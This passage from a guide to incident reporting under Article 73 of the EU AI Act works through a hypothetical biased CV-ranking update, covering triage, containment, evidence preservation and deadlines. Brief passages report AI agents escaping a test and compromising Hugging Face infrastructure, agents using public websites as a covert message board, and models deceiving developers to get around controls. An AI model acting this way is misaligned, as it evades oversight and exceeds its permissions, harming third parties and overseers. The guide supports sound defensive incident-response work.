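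The Commission would exclude harm that results from wrong and unexpected use or from users' unexpected errors, such as a radiographer uploading the wrong patient's scan. A doctor who trusts a mistaken analysis presented with confidence has probably not made an unexpected error. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, so a provider can hardly call such trust unexpected.

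Under paragraph 2 of *Article 73*, the provider doesn't need proof to report. It must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and in any event within the legal time limit. Neither the Act nor the draft gives a percentage. A garbled sentence in the draft uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable", so it is unclear whether the likelihood must exceed 50%. EU medical device law refers to a "reasonably possible" link, which sounds less demanding. A sensible working rule is to treat a link as reasonably likely when the system is the best available explanation for the harm, even if other explanations remain.

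In the CV-ranking case, the result depends on whether the company assesses each woman's rejection separately or all of them together. The February version rejects 8,300 women a week, about 8,000 of whom would have missed the shortlist without the update. The chance that the update caused any particular rejection is therefore roughly 300 in 8,300, or 3.6%, which is too low to show a likely link in any single case. The link is very strong for the group, because the shortlisting rate for women fell after the update and so large a gap would almost never arise by chance.

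The legal lead should therefore assess the group. Besides, equality law does not require proof of a lost job. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court of Justice accepted that applicants can claim compensation for sex discrimination in recruitment even if they would not have got the job.

### Criticism of the draft

DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the vague terms in Article 3(49), which continued after the Commission published its draft guidance. BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, asked for proportionality in what counts as serious. The most detailed objections are in AFME's *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written for banks and other firms in wholesale finance. AFME points out that the Commission gives a figure for property damage but no criteria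 for "large scale", and that other parts of the draft seem to include single cases. The draft's credit-scoring example does concern one person and one loan. AFME also finds it confusing to combine "likely" and "indirect" causes without any numbers.

These complaints are fair, but a fixed number would also cause problems, since 100 rejected applicants could be half of one employer's candidates or a tiny fraction of another's. Until the Commission offers something better, the Irish company could use the 100-person figure from its severity scale as a working threshold, with an exception for grave individual cases.

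AFME's complaint about duplicate reports is weaker. In one of its examples, which resembles the February update, a supplier changes a general-purpose model, and a recruitment system built on it begins to exclude or mark down one group. AFME objects that employment law already covers such cases, and it considers breach reports under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) always equivalent to reports under Article 73. But equality law relies largely on victims to bring claims, and the women in the example don't know that anything happened to them. The GDPR requires a breach report when a security failure leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. A biased ranking can occur without any of these, so a report under the AI Act might be the only one an authority receives.

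The Commission may not have received some objections in full. The consultation form had an extremely short character limit, so Pandit (2025) published longer versions of the AI Accountability Lab's answers in *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*. The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly to any of the criticism.

### A triage procedure

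The legal lead can work through the following questions in order. The first pass should take about an hour, using whatever facts are available.

| Question | Who decides | What to record | If the answer is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does Article 73 apply to this system? | Legal lead | Category, version, date of first sale, any grace period | Assume it does |
| 2. Did the system fail or behave unexpectedly? | Technical lead | Expected and actual results | Assume it did |
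| 3. Has one of the four harms occurred? | Legal lead, with an expert such as a doctor | Evidence for each harm, number of people | Ask the deployer the same day and go on to question 4 |
| 4. Is it reasonably likely that the system led to the harm? | Legal lead, advised by the technical lead | Evidence for and against, other possible causes | Assume it is, unless the evidence favours another cause |
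| 5. Was the use intended or reasonably foreseeable? | Legal lead, with the product manager | The instructions and what the user did | Assume it was |
| 6. Does another law limit what the company must report under Article 73? | Legal lead | The law, the authority, the harms it covers | Prepare both reports |
| 7. If this is not a serious incident, must the authorities still hear about a risk? | Legal lead and incident lead | Reasons, date of the next review | Ask an outside lawyer within a day |

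One person should be able to classify an event as serious, but a decision that it is not serious should need two signatures. Neither signatory should come from the team that built the system, because that team has a stake in the decision.

An event can stay unclear for weeks. If there are signs of a listed harm and question 3 or 4 is still open after three days, the company should treat the event as serious and prepare an initial report, which the Act allows to be incomplete. If the event may involve critical infrastructure or affect people in several countries, the company should wait no longer than one day, because some reporting limits are as short as two days. If there is no sign of a listed harm, the company should not presume that the event is serious. Otherwise, it would report every unexplained drop in accuracy to an authority.

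When staff decide not to report an event, they should take particular care to write down their reasons, since an authority that later learns of the event will ask for them. They should also reopen the file when new facts arrive, such as a similar complaint from a second customer.

### Four cases

The **CV-ranking system** is high-risk, it has no grace period, and its results changed unexpectedly after an update. Question 3 is the difficult one. Directive 2006/54/EC forbids both deliberate exclusion and neutral practices that put women at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. The company could argue that the Commission's example concerns a system that "excludes" women, while this one still shortlists 17% of them. The update might also have given more weight to a genuine job requirement, such as a licence that more men hold.

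Neither argument is strong enough to justify not reporting the event. It affects about 300 women a week at 40 employers in three countries, which is a large scale on any ordinary reading, and on 6 March the company has no justification to offer. The model had changed while the applicants had not, so the causal link is at least reasonably likely. The legal lead should classify the event as a serious incident that day, then check whether it is also a "widespread infringement", which would shorten the time limit.

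Suppose an emergency department's AI system gives a woman with chest pain too low an urgency score, but a nurse notices within minutes and the patient is treated on time. No harm has occurred, so this is a near miss, and Article 73 does not require a report. Before closing the file, staff should check how the patient recovered and whether the same version scored earlier patients too low. If one of them waited for hours and needed an unplanned operation, a serious incident had already happened before the nurse noticed the error.

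If the triage system is a medical device, the manufacturer may have to report the near miss under device law. Article 73 then covers only infringements of fundamental rights, while device law governs harm to health and includes events that "might have led" to death or a serious deterioration in health.

Suppose the chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website gives a customer false advice that two medicines are safe together, and the customer takes both and spends three nights in hospital. The pharmacy's own scale should put the case at level 1, because the harm to health is serious and the advice probably led to it. But Article 73 would not require a report of the hospital stay. It covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary customer-service chatbot usually isn't one. If the company sells the chatbot as a source of medical advice, it may be a medical device, and the hospital stay would then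 fall under device law.

A chatbot that a public authority uses to assess welfare claims is different, because Annex III lists that use. If false information from the chatbot led to hundreds of unlawful refusals, the provider would probably have to report an infringement of fundamental rights. It is less clear whether money lost through bad advice counts as harm to property, because the European Commission discusses property mainly as things that somebody can buy, repair or restore.

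Suppose an AI system that forecasts electricity demand underestimates it on a winter evening, and the grid operator has to cut off 30,000 homes for three hours. Annex III covers AI in the electricity supply only if it is a safety component. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes safety components in critical infrastructure as those whose failure could put people's life and health at risk. A forecast that traders use to buy electricity probably doesn't qualify, but one that helps prevent overloads might.

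Even if the system is high-risk, (b) does not apply, because the outage may be serious but is not irreversible. For a high-risk system, the outage would count as a serious incident if it led to the death of a patient on a home ventilator, or if the overload destroyed a transformer that would take two years to replace. If nobody knows the transformer's condition within two days, the European Commission advises sending an initial report.

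Question 6 matters here too. Under Article 73(9), providers subject to equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission treats the whole electricity sector as covered because grid operators already report incidents under EU laws on cybersecurity and critical entities. But Article 73(9) refers to the provider, and a software company that sells forecasts to a grid operator may not be subject to those laws itself, so it should not assume that its customer's report is enough.

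Even an exempt provider would have to report some outages. In one of the Commission's examples, a system for rationing electricity uses a proxy for household income and systematically cuts off poorer areas. That can breach the right to non-discrimination, even if the power is back within hours.

### Near misses and small harms

One reason for the Act to leave out near misses is the number of reports they would generate. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty could burden companies and authorities, particularly if someone has to review each report by hand. If the CV-ranking system ranked 1% of applicants badly and recruiters corrected every case, a duty to report near misses would produce 200 reports a week from one product.

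Other articles partly fill the gap. Under Article 20(2), a provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate and inform the market surveillance authority, even if nobody has been hurt. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26(5). The procedure has a seventh question because of these duties. The risk must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. One wrong triage score may not meet that test, but a version that repeatedly underrates chest pain in women would.

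The European Commission says the first purpose of Article 73 is to create an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Reporting near misses would serve this purpose because it could alert authorities before someone dies. The EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services already cover incidents that are "capable of causing" severe disruption.

Some US states also require reports before harm occurs. Sidhu and colleagues describe California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition.

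The EU definition misses events like the one OpenAI confirmed in September 2026, in which a swarm of its AI agents had used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, Hennis (2026) compares the episode with the definition's four harms and finds that none fits. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, no known account points to a breach of fundamental-rights law, and a few posts on an abandoned wiki hardly amount to serious harm to property. No authority has ruled on the question, but this reading is convincing. OpenAI said it needed to disclose more about such behaviour.

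Opponents of a wider reporting duty have good arguments besides the extra paperwork. There is no agreement on what counts as a near miss, so two companies with the same product could report very different numbers. Staff may also stop looking for near misses if each one goes to a body that can fine their employer. A confidential reporting scheme could avoid this problem. NASA has run one for aviation safety in the United States since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally may not use the reports to punish those who file them.

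A duty to report near misses would be worthwhile if it covered only those that could have killed someone or are likely to recur at other companies, especially with a confidential channel for reporting the rest. A duty to report every near miss would probably do more harm than good. Until the EU creates a narrower duty or a confidential channel, companies can record near misses at level 4 and share the important ones with customers and suppliers.

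Harms that are small individually but large in total need separate treatment because they have occurred in practice. Under the plan, cases with the same suspected cause count as one incident. A company that instead assessed each of the 40 employers separately might report nothing. The European Commission notes that an assessment of seriousness should generally consider the scale and scope of the harm, which supports adding the cases together.

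However, a provider can add up only the harm it can see. If ten companies built ranking systems on the same supplier's model, and a change to that model caused 30 women a week to lose their place at each company, the total would again be 300, but each company might conclude that its share was too small to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite the argument that reporting all incidents would expose such "systemic" harms, and this is probably the best reason for a wider reporting duty.

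Authorities could find these patterns without a separate report on every rejected applicant. Medical device law requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks. The AI Act has no similar rule, though one would let an authority compare trends across the ten companies.

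## Stopping the harm while preserving the evidence

When the legal lead classifies the February fall as a serious incident, the ranking is still running, and about 40 more women lose a place on a shortlist each day. An engineer could end this within minutes by overwriting the February version with the January one, but that would destroy the best evidence of what went wrong, and the AI Act restricts such changes. The incident lead needs a containment measure that stops the harm and leaves the faulty version intact.

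### Six ways to contain an incident

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify cases of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. The true share may be lower, because harms stopped within minutes are less likely to be recorded. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means. Cases of economic, informational or societal harm mostly lacked legal or institutional means, such as the authority to stop the system. The plan should give the incident lead that authority in advance, leaving only the choice of method. The speeds below are rough and assume that the provider has already built and tested the measure.

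| Measure | Speed | Side effects | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Seconds to minutes | Customers also lose the parts that work | Nobody can do the work by hand |
| Switching off one function or user group | Minutes | Some customers work without the function | The software cannot separate the affected users |
| Returning to an earlier version | Minutes to hours | Later improvements and security fixes disappear | The earlier version has the same fault or no longer runs |
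| Adding human review | Hours to days | Delays and staff costs | Reviewers have too many cases or trust the system too much |
| Filtering outputs | Minutes for a simple rule, days for a trained filter | The filter also blocks harmless outputs | No single output looks wrong |
| Withdrawing an agent's permissions and credentials | Seconds to minutes | Tasks stop halfway; programs that share the credentials stop too | The agent has already acted, or still has access by another route |

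Shutting down the CV ranking for a day would do little damage. Each employer would have about 70 applications waiting, which a recruiter could read in under two and a half hours or leave until the next day. A hospital that loses its sepsis warnings can't wait a day. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that a deployment must never create technical or operational dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. An employer that has dismissed the recruiters who used to read CVs has created an operational dependency.

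Switching off one user group works only if the software can distinguish between groups. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. The Irish company can choose a version for each employer, but that doesn't help here because the fall affects all 40 employers.

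Going back to an earlier version won't help if that version has the same fault, or if the cause lies in something both versions use, such as a supplier's model. The company can check before it switches by running 2,000 of last week's applications from women through the January version on a separate server. The February version will have shortlisted about 340 of them. If the January version shortlists about 400, going back should work. If it also shortlists about 340, the team has to pause the ranking instead.

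Human review would have to cover the rejected applicants. Recruiters who checked only the shortlists would find nothing wrong, because the rejected women are not on them.

Output filters suit harms visible in a single output, such as a fake nude or a dangerous dose of medicine. They cannot recognise a single unfairly ranked CV. A rule that added 300 women a week to the shortlists would select people by sex, which may be unlawful. It would also close the gap that the Monday check measures without fixing the fault.

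### Stopping an agent

An AI agent is harder to contain because it acts in other systems. *SoK* (2026), a review of the ways in which attackers can exploit agents, recommends four steps for isolating a suspect agent:

- revoke its credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems;
- block its outgoing traffic;
- freeze its queue of tasks;
- take a snapshot of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

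Staff should take the snapshot before anyone closes the sandbox, or they may lose the agent's working memory.

None of this undoes what the agent has already done. If an agent had sent the rejection emails, revoking its access would not recall them, and the employers would have to write to the applicants again. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* covers cases in which a system acted faster than its overseers could intervene and losses occurred. In such cases, the operator should halt the system, audit everything it did in that period and repair the harm.

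The activity may also continue elsewhere, for example through a second agent or a job scheduled on another server. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped an internal test compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Companies that run agents should therefore keep records to help them recognise their agents' traffic when an outsider complains.

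People may be too slow to stop an agent that takes many actions a minute. *AIR* (2026) builds containment, recovery and the prevention of repeat incidents into the agent's working cycle, so that software can react between steps. This is useful, but a safeguard inside that cycle may fail along with the agent, so someone outside it should still be able to revoke the agent's credentials.

### What the law requires of providers and deployers

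Article 14 makes the ability to stop a high-risk system a design requirement, because a provider can't improvise a stop that its product lacks. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider either builds the measures in or specifies them for the deployer to set up.

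Perez objects that the rule doesn't settle who may stop the system and when, or what counts as a safe state. Each provider has to answer these questions for its own product. For the CV ranking, a safe state would keep new applications waiting in a queue. If an employer's software treated an application without a score as a rejection, pressing the stop button would reject everyone who applied afterwards.

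A deployer that has to suspend a system under Article 26(5) must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

In its draft guidance, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours and considers a provider unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. Article 73 then applies to the deployer with the necessary changes, so an employer that cannot reach the Irish company would also have to preserve the evidence.

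Article 26(5) expressly requires suspension only when the system is used in line with its instructions. If a recruiter had used the ranking for jobs it was never meant to cover, the employer should still have stopped, because Article 26(1) requires it to follow the instructions.

Once a provider has reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching more customers, while a recall takes it back from existing customers or puts it out of service there. The Irish company could withdraw the February version by no longer offering it to new employers, and disable it for the existing 40 by moving them to another version.

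As of 6 March, the February version's results for women no longer match the company's own tests. Article 15 of the Act requires consistent performance, so the company has enough reason to act even though nobody has proved a breach.

The Act has no rule on when a deployer may end a suspension. This gap is common. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None of them fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

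### The rule against altering the evidence

Article 20 requires immediate action, but Article 73(6) can seem to require the opposite. Before informing the authorities, a provider must not "perform any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" if the change may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Read literally, the two rules hardly conflict. Paragraph 6 restricts investigations, and a provider that returns to an older version to stop harm is not investigating anything. The paragraph also deals with the period after the provider has reported the incident. The European Commission reads it more broadly in its draft. Any change that could hamper the assessment, or the measures that authorities can take under EU market surveillance law, would count as an alteration. The draft lists three factors:

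- whether the change affects components directly involved in the incident, for example through a software update, new hardware or a different configuration;
- whether it affects data that the investigation needs, for example by overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools;
- whether it makes the sequence of events harder to reconstruct, for example by modifying logs, sensor data or the decision-making algorithm.

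Freshfields describes these as changes that could make later analysis unreliable. Overwriting the February model would clearly be one. Even a shutdown could be one if it disabled the monitoring tools or erased data held in memory.

The draft isn't law, but following the broad reading costs little, because the provider only has to inform the authorities and need not wait for their permission. An authority has seven days after a report to take measures. If the Irish company had to wait that long, about 300 more women would lose a place. Instead, it can contain the harm in this order:

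1. Pause every automatic job that could change the evidence, such as log deletion, retraining and scheduled updates.
2. Copy the faulty version and its data to storage that nobody can overwrite.
3. Tell the authorities what will change, when, where the copy is and whom they can call.
4. Send new applications to the January version on a separate server. Leave the February version in place, without users.
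5. Inform the authorities again before anyone alters the February version itself.

The message in step 3 may be unnecessary, since redirecting traffic leaves the faulty model untouched. But redirecting traffic also changes the configuration, and sending a short email avoids a dispute over whether the message was needed. The legal lead should prepare the text in advance, with blanks for the version and time.

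When a machine is about to injure someone, there may be no time even to email the authorities first. The Act contains no express exception for emergencies, but the provider should stop the machine, save what evidence it can and inform the authorities straight afterwards. Stopping the machine is not in itself an investigation, and a provider would find it hard to justify an injury by citing paragraph 6.

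### What to save

An investigator needs enough material to run the faulty version again on the same inputs and to see what people did with the results.

| Evidence | What to include | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model file, software libraries, release date | An update overwrites it, or a supplier retires the model |
| Configuration | Shortlisting threshold, each employer's settings | An engineer changes a setting to test an idea |
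| Prompts | Standing instructions to a language model, templates, randomness settings | Somebody edits the text without keeping the old one |
| Inputs and outputs | Applications, scores, ranks, shortlists, times | Automatic deletion, or logs that keep only a sample |
| Retrieved data | Documents and search results, as the system found them | The source changes |
| Tool calls | Each action by an agent, its result, the agent's memory | The sandbox closes |
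| Human decisions | Recruiters' changes to the ranking, approval of the update, the incident log | Chat messages expire and people forget |

Staff should first save the evidence that will disappear soonest. For an agent, that is usually its memory, and for the CV ranking, it is any log close to its deletion date. They should also save the January version and its results, because investigators will compare the two.

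Storage is seldom a reason to save only a sample. At 200 kilobytes per application, a full week takes up about four gigabytes.

Each file needs a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches. *SoK* also recommends tamper-evident logs and a timeline of the response that records each decision. Engineers should work on a second copy of the files and leave the first one sealed.

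A company that uses a supplier's model over the internet cannot copy it, so it should immediately ask the supplier to keep the version available. It should also run a fixed set of test CVs through that version while it is still available. A system that continues to learn in use changes with every new case, so the team should stop the learning before copying the system.

### How long to keep it, and the limits of data protection law

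Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, may set a different period. Under Article 21(2), an authority can demand access to the provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough after an incident. In Ireland, for example, a rejected job applicant generally has six months to bring a discrimination complaint and may get an extension to twelve. An employer that deleted its logs on schedule could lose the evidence before the complaint arrived. So once an incident begins, the legal lead should order a hold, which suspends deletion of the relevant records until the lead lifts it in writing.

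Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for much longer, ten years after the system goes on the market. For the CV-ranking system, that means until January 2038. The Act doesn't mention incident files separately. The simplest policy is to keep them for the same ten years, after removing any personal data about applicants that is no longer needed.

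The GDPR allows a company to keep personal data only if it is necessary for a stated purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. The company can refuse a request for erasure if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. The Irish company could justify keeping all applications since the February update, and those from a similar period before it for comparison, but it would struggle to justify keeping every application it has ever received. It should limit access to the sealed copy and replace names with codes in the working copy.

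The employers also control the data, so one that deletes rejected applications after three months might instruct the company to do the same during the investigation. The AI Act's retention rule gives the company grounds to keep the logs, but the logs may not include the CVs. The contract's terms on logs should therefore extend to CVs after a suspected serious incident.

A hold does not override the deletion rule in Article 4a for data on ethnicity or disability. Before the deletion deadline, the company should save its calculations and any totals large enough not to identify anyone.

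### The first 24 hours of the CV-ranking incident

The times below follow the company's response targets for level 2.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 March, 10:00 | The alert reaches the data scientist on call, who checks the calculation. The gap appears in all three countries and began with the February version. |
| 10:30 | The data scientist pauses log deletion, retraining and scheduled updates. |
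| 11:00 | The incident lead takes over, sets level 2, opens the decision log and calls the legal lead. |
| 11:15 | The company asks all 40 employers to stop using the rankings, hold any rejections they have not sent and keep their logs. |
| 11:30 | Engineers copy the February version, its settings, the applications and the results. A colleague checks the fingerprints. |
| 12:15 | The legal lead classifies the event as a serious incident. |
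| 13:00 | The test on 2,000 applications is ready: the January version shortlists about 400. The incident lead decides to go back to it. |
| 13:15 | The legal lead emails the authorities in Ireland, Germany and Spain about the switch. |
| 13:30 | Engineers send new applications to the January version. The February version stays intact, without users. |
| 14:00 | The technical lead confirms that every new result carries the January version number. The company informs the employers in writing. |
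| 18:00 | Staff finish a list of all applications since the update and phone the employers that have not replied. |
| Overnight | The person on call watches the new shortlists and the mailbox for the authorities. |
| Tuesday 7 March, 10:00 | The incident lead reviews the log and assigns the next day's work. |

The 11:15 message is the fastest containment measure of the day. It doesn't change the system, so it raises no problem under Article 73(6), and it protects applicants whose rejections are still pending. It also gives each employer reason to consider that the ranking presents a risk, so all 40 employers may have to inform their authority under Article 26(5). The message should mention this possible duty and include a reference number for the incident, because the authorities may otherwise mistake one incident for 40.

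Saving the evidence first does very little harm here. If applications arrive evenly through the week, the February version handles about 400 between the alert and the switch, and about six women would lose a place. Employers that hold their rejections can still reverse those six decisions. If the company had switched without testing and then found the same fault in the January version, it would have lost far more time.

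The mailbox needs watching overnight because the European Commission's draft expects providers to respond to authorities within 24 hours.

By Tuesday morning the January version will have ranked about 1,200 applications from each sex. With so few, chance alone typically moves the gap by about 1.6 percentage points, so Tuesday's figure will be weak evidence either way. Until Thursday afternoon, when the company can check three full days of results, the test on last week's applications is better evidence that the switch worked.

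## Reporting to authorities and telling the people affected

By Tuesday morning, 7 March 2028, the January version is ranking new applications again, and the Irish company has emailed the authorities about the switch. That email does not replace the formal report of a serious incident under Article 73 of the AI Act. The company still has to work out when the report is due, which authorities should get it and what to tell the women who lost a place.

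### The time limits

A report is due as soon as a link between the system and the harm is reasonably likely. The number of days given in *Article 73* is the maximum, and it depends on the kind of incident.

| Serious incident | Latest report after the awareness date | If the awareness date is 6 March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Any not listed below | 15 days | Tuesday 21 March |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Thursday 16 March |
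| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Wednesday 8 March |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | Wednesday 8 March |

If an incident fits more than one row, the provider should follow the shortest time limit. If someone dies, the report is due as soon as the provider suspects that the system caused the death.

The dates in the table follow Regulation 1182/71, the EU's general rule on counting time. It leaves out the day of the event and includes weekends and public holidays. If the last day is not a working day, the period runs to the end of the next working day. Any period of two days or more must also contain at least two working days. A company that learned of a widespread infringement on a Friday would normally have until the end of Tuesday.

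The Irish company should aim to report by midday on Tuesday rather than plan around the latest date. Its legal lead concluded at 12:15 on Monday that the update had probably caused the fall, so the duty to report immediately began then. A report on 21 March would be late even if the 15-day limit applied. The European Commission reads "immediately" as within 24 hours when a deployer has to inform a provider. Its draft gives no figure for providers, but they would be unwise to count on having longer.

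### When awareness begins

Neither the Act nor the Commission's draft defines awareness, and guidance on related laws differs on when it begins. Under EU guidance on medical devices, it begins on the day the first employee or representative of the manufacturer receives information about a possible serious incident. Under guidelines on the GDPR, it begins when the organisation is reasonably certain that a data breach has occurred.

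In the example, both approaches start the period on Monday 6 March. But suppose an employer in Cork had emailed the company's support desk on Thursday 2 March about a shortlist with oddly few women. If the period started with that email, the two-day limit would expire at the end of 6 March, the day of the alert. Under the GDPR approach, the period would still start with the alert, because one employer's odd shortlist could easily be due to chance.

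The GDPR approach suits harms that are visible only across many cases. However, the AI Act has the same reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and two days as device law, and the Commission's draft borrows from device guidance to explain harm to health. An authority might borrow the device rule on awareness too. Support staff should therefore record when each complaint arrives and pass on any sign of unequal treatment the same day.

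The 15-day deadline for reporting a serious incident can probably start before the provider knows that its system caused the harm. The Act already requires an immediate report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and adds that the report must come within 15 days of awareness "in any event". If awareness began only when the provider knew of the link, the 15-day limit would add almost nothing.

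The time limits for reporting run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, but the Act doesn't specify when the deployer's awareness counts. On a broad reading, the period starts as soon as the deployer discovers the incident, even if the provider knows nothing. This would stop a provider from benefiting when deployers don't tell it about incidents. On a narrow reading, the deployer's awareness counts only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place, for example because the provider hasn't responded within 24 hours.

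The narrow reading is more convincing. Article 73(5) uses the same phrase for the company that submits the initial report, and there it can only mean a deployer that is doing the reporting. A provider also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. But no court has decided the question. On the broad reading, the clock starts when the employer notices the problem, so an employer that took 24 hours to call would leave the provider one day to meet the two-day limit. That risk is a good reason to keep the 24-hour notice clause in the contract and to ask employers when they first noticed the problem.

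### Which authority receives the report

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of each Member State where the incident occurred, wherever the provider is based. If the provider does not know exactly where the incident occurred, the Commission's draft uses the deployer's business location. A woman in Poland who applied to an employer in Berlin would therefore normally be included in the German case. The Irish company has to send three reports, to Ireland, Germany and Spain.

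Since July 2026, providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision report to that office instead, under Article 75(1a), an addition to the Act. The same time limits apply. The office supervises systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, with exceptions including AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems from financial institutions and law enforcement bodies. Its authority over very large online platforms would probably cover a candidate-ranking system built into LinkedIn, which the EU has designated as such a platform.

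If the Irish company had built its CV-ranking system on an unrelated supplier's model, it would still report to the three national authorities. If the supplier sold its own CV-ranking system based on that model, it would report to the AI Office.

Under the new rule, the AI Office must promptly pass the report to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated, but the Act does not expressly require it to inform the authorities where the harm occurred. If an Irish provider's system caused harm in Germany and Spain, the AI Office would inform the Irish authority, while the German and Spanish authorities might first hear from local employers. Employers outside the provider's group remain under national supervision, so they would send any notice of their own to their national authority.

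### Is the February fall a widespread infringement?

The answer decides whether the latest date is 8 March or 21 March. Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement as an act or omission contrary to EU law protecting individuals' interests that meets certain conditions. The definition has two parts:

- Part (a) requires actual or likely harm to the collective interests of people living in at least two Member States other than the one where the act originated or took place, or where the provider is based. For an infringement by a deployer, the deployer's own country also does not count.
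- Part (b) requires actual or likely harm to collective interests from an infringement with common features, such as the same unlawful practice, which the same operator commits at the same time in at least three Member States.

The February fall appears to meet both parts. The company released the update from Ireland, and it affected women living in Germany and Spain, which satisfies part (a). The same version ran in all three countries at the same time, which satisfies part (b).

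The company's lawyers might argue that, because EU law on sex discrimination in recruitment is aimed mainly at employers, 40 separate employers committed 40 separate infringements, none of them spanning three countries. But the company itself made an error by releasing an update that ranked women lower. That may breach the AI Act's rules on risk management and consistent performance, which also protect individuals. Under the Commission's draft, "act or omission" includes anything causally related to the high-risk system.

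The other objection is that fair shortlists are narrower than the draft's examples of "collective interests", which are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. However, the list of examples is not closed, and the draft describes a collective interest as one that a group shares rather than a single person. Equal treatment of female applicants fits that description.

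In other cases, a drafting flaw could matter because Article 3(61) has neither "and" nor "or" between its two parts. The EU's consumer protection regulation, which contains a very similar definition, uses "or", and the AI Act probably means the same. If the company sold only to employers in Germany and Spain, it would meet part (a) but not part (b), so the time limit could depend on the missing word. If it sold only in Ireland and Germany, it would meet neither part and the 15-day limit would apply.

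Under the draft, the two-day limit covers a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. This follows from the wording of Article 73(3), which shortens the time for a report that is already due under paragraph 1. The legal lead has classified the fall as a serious incident, so the company should treat 8 March as its deadline. If an authority later decides that 15 days applied, the company will have lost nothing by reporting early.

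### Providers with a narrower duty

If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73(9) requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft applies this exemption to critical infrastructure, and to financial and public bodies that already have to report under other EU laws.

Article 73(10) does the same for AI in medical devices and requires the report to go to a national authority that each Member State chooses for this purpose. A manufacturer whose triage device repeatedly underrates chest pain in women might therefore have to report the harm to patients and the sex discrimination separately, possibly to different authorities.

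Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, is too generous in welcoming this arrangement as a way to avoid duplicate reports and ensure legal certainty. The draft says that Article 73 may overlap with the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, and that an explanation of how they fit together will follow. Makers of lifts and toys with high-risk AI may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and product law. The exemption also would not help a bank that sold a biased recruitment system, because discrimination is the one kind of harm that always remains reportable under Article 73.

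### Parallel duties under other laws

An AI incident can also be a security breach or a device failure, each with its own time limit for reporting. The table covers the five EU regimes most likely to apply. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products. Its time limits come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, and manufacturers have had to follow them since 11 September 2026.

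| Law | Trigger | Time limits | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority |
| NIS2 (cybersecurity of essential and important services) | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month of the notification | National computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or other competent authority |
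| DORA (digital resilience of financial firms) | Major IT incident | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major and at most 24 hours from awareness; intermediate report 72 hours later; final report within another month | Financial supervisor |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident in a product | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or within a month for a severe incident | CSIRT where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, through one platform |
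| Medical device regulations | Serious incident, including one that might have led to death or serious deterioration in health | 15 days; 10 for death or an unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat | Device authority where the incident occurred |

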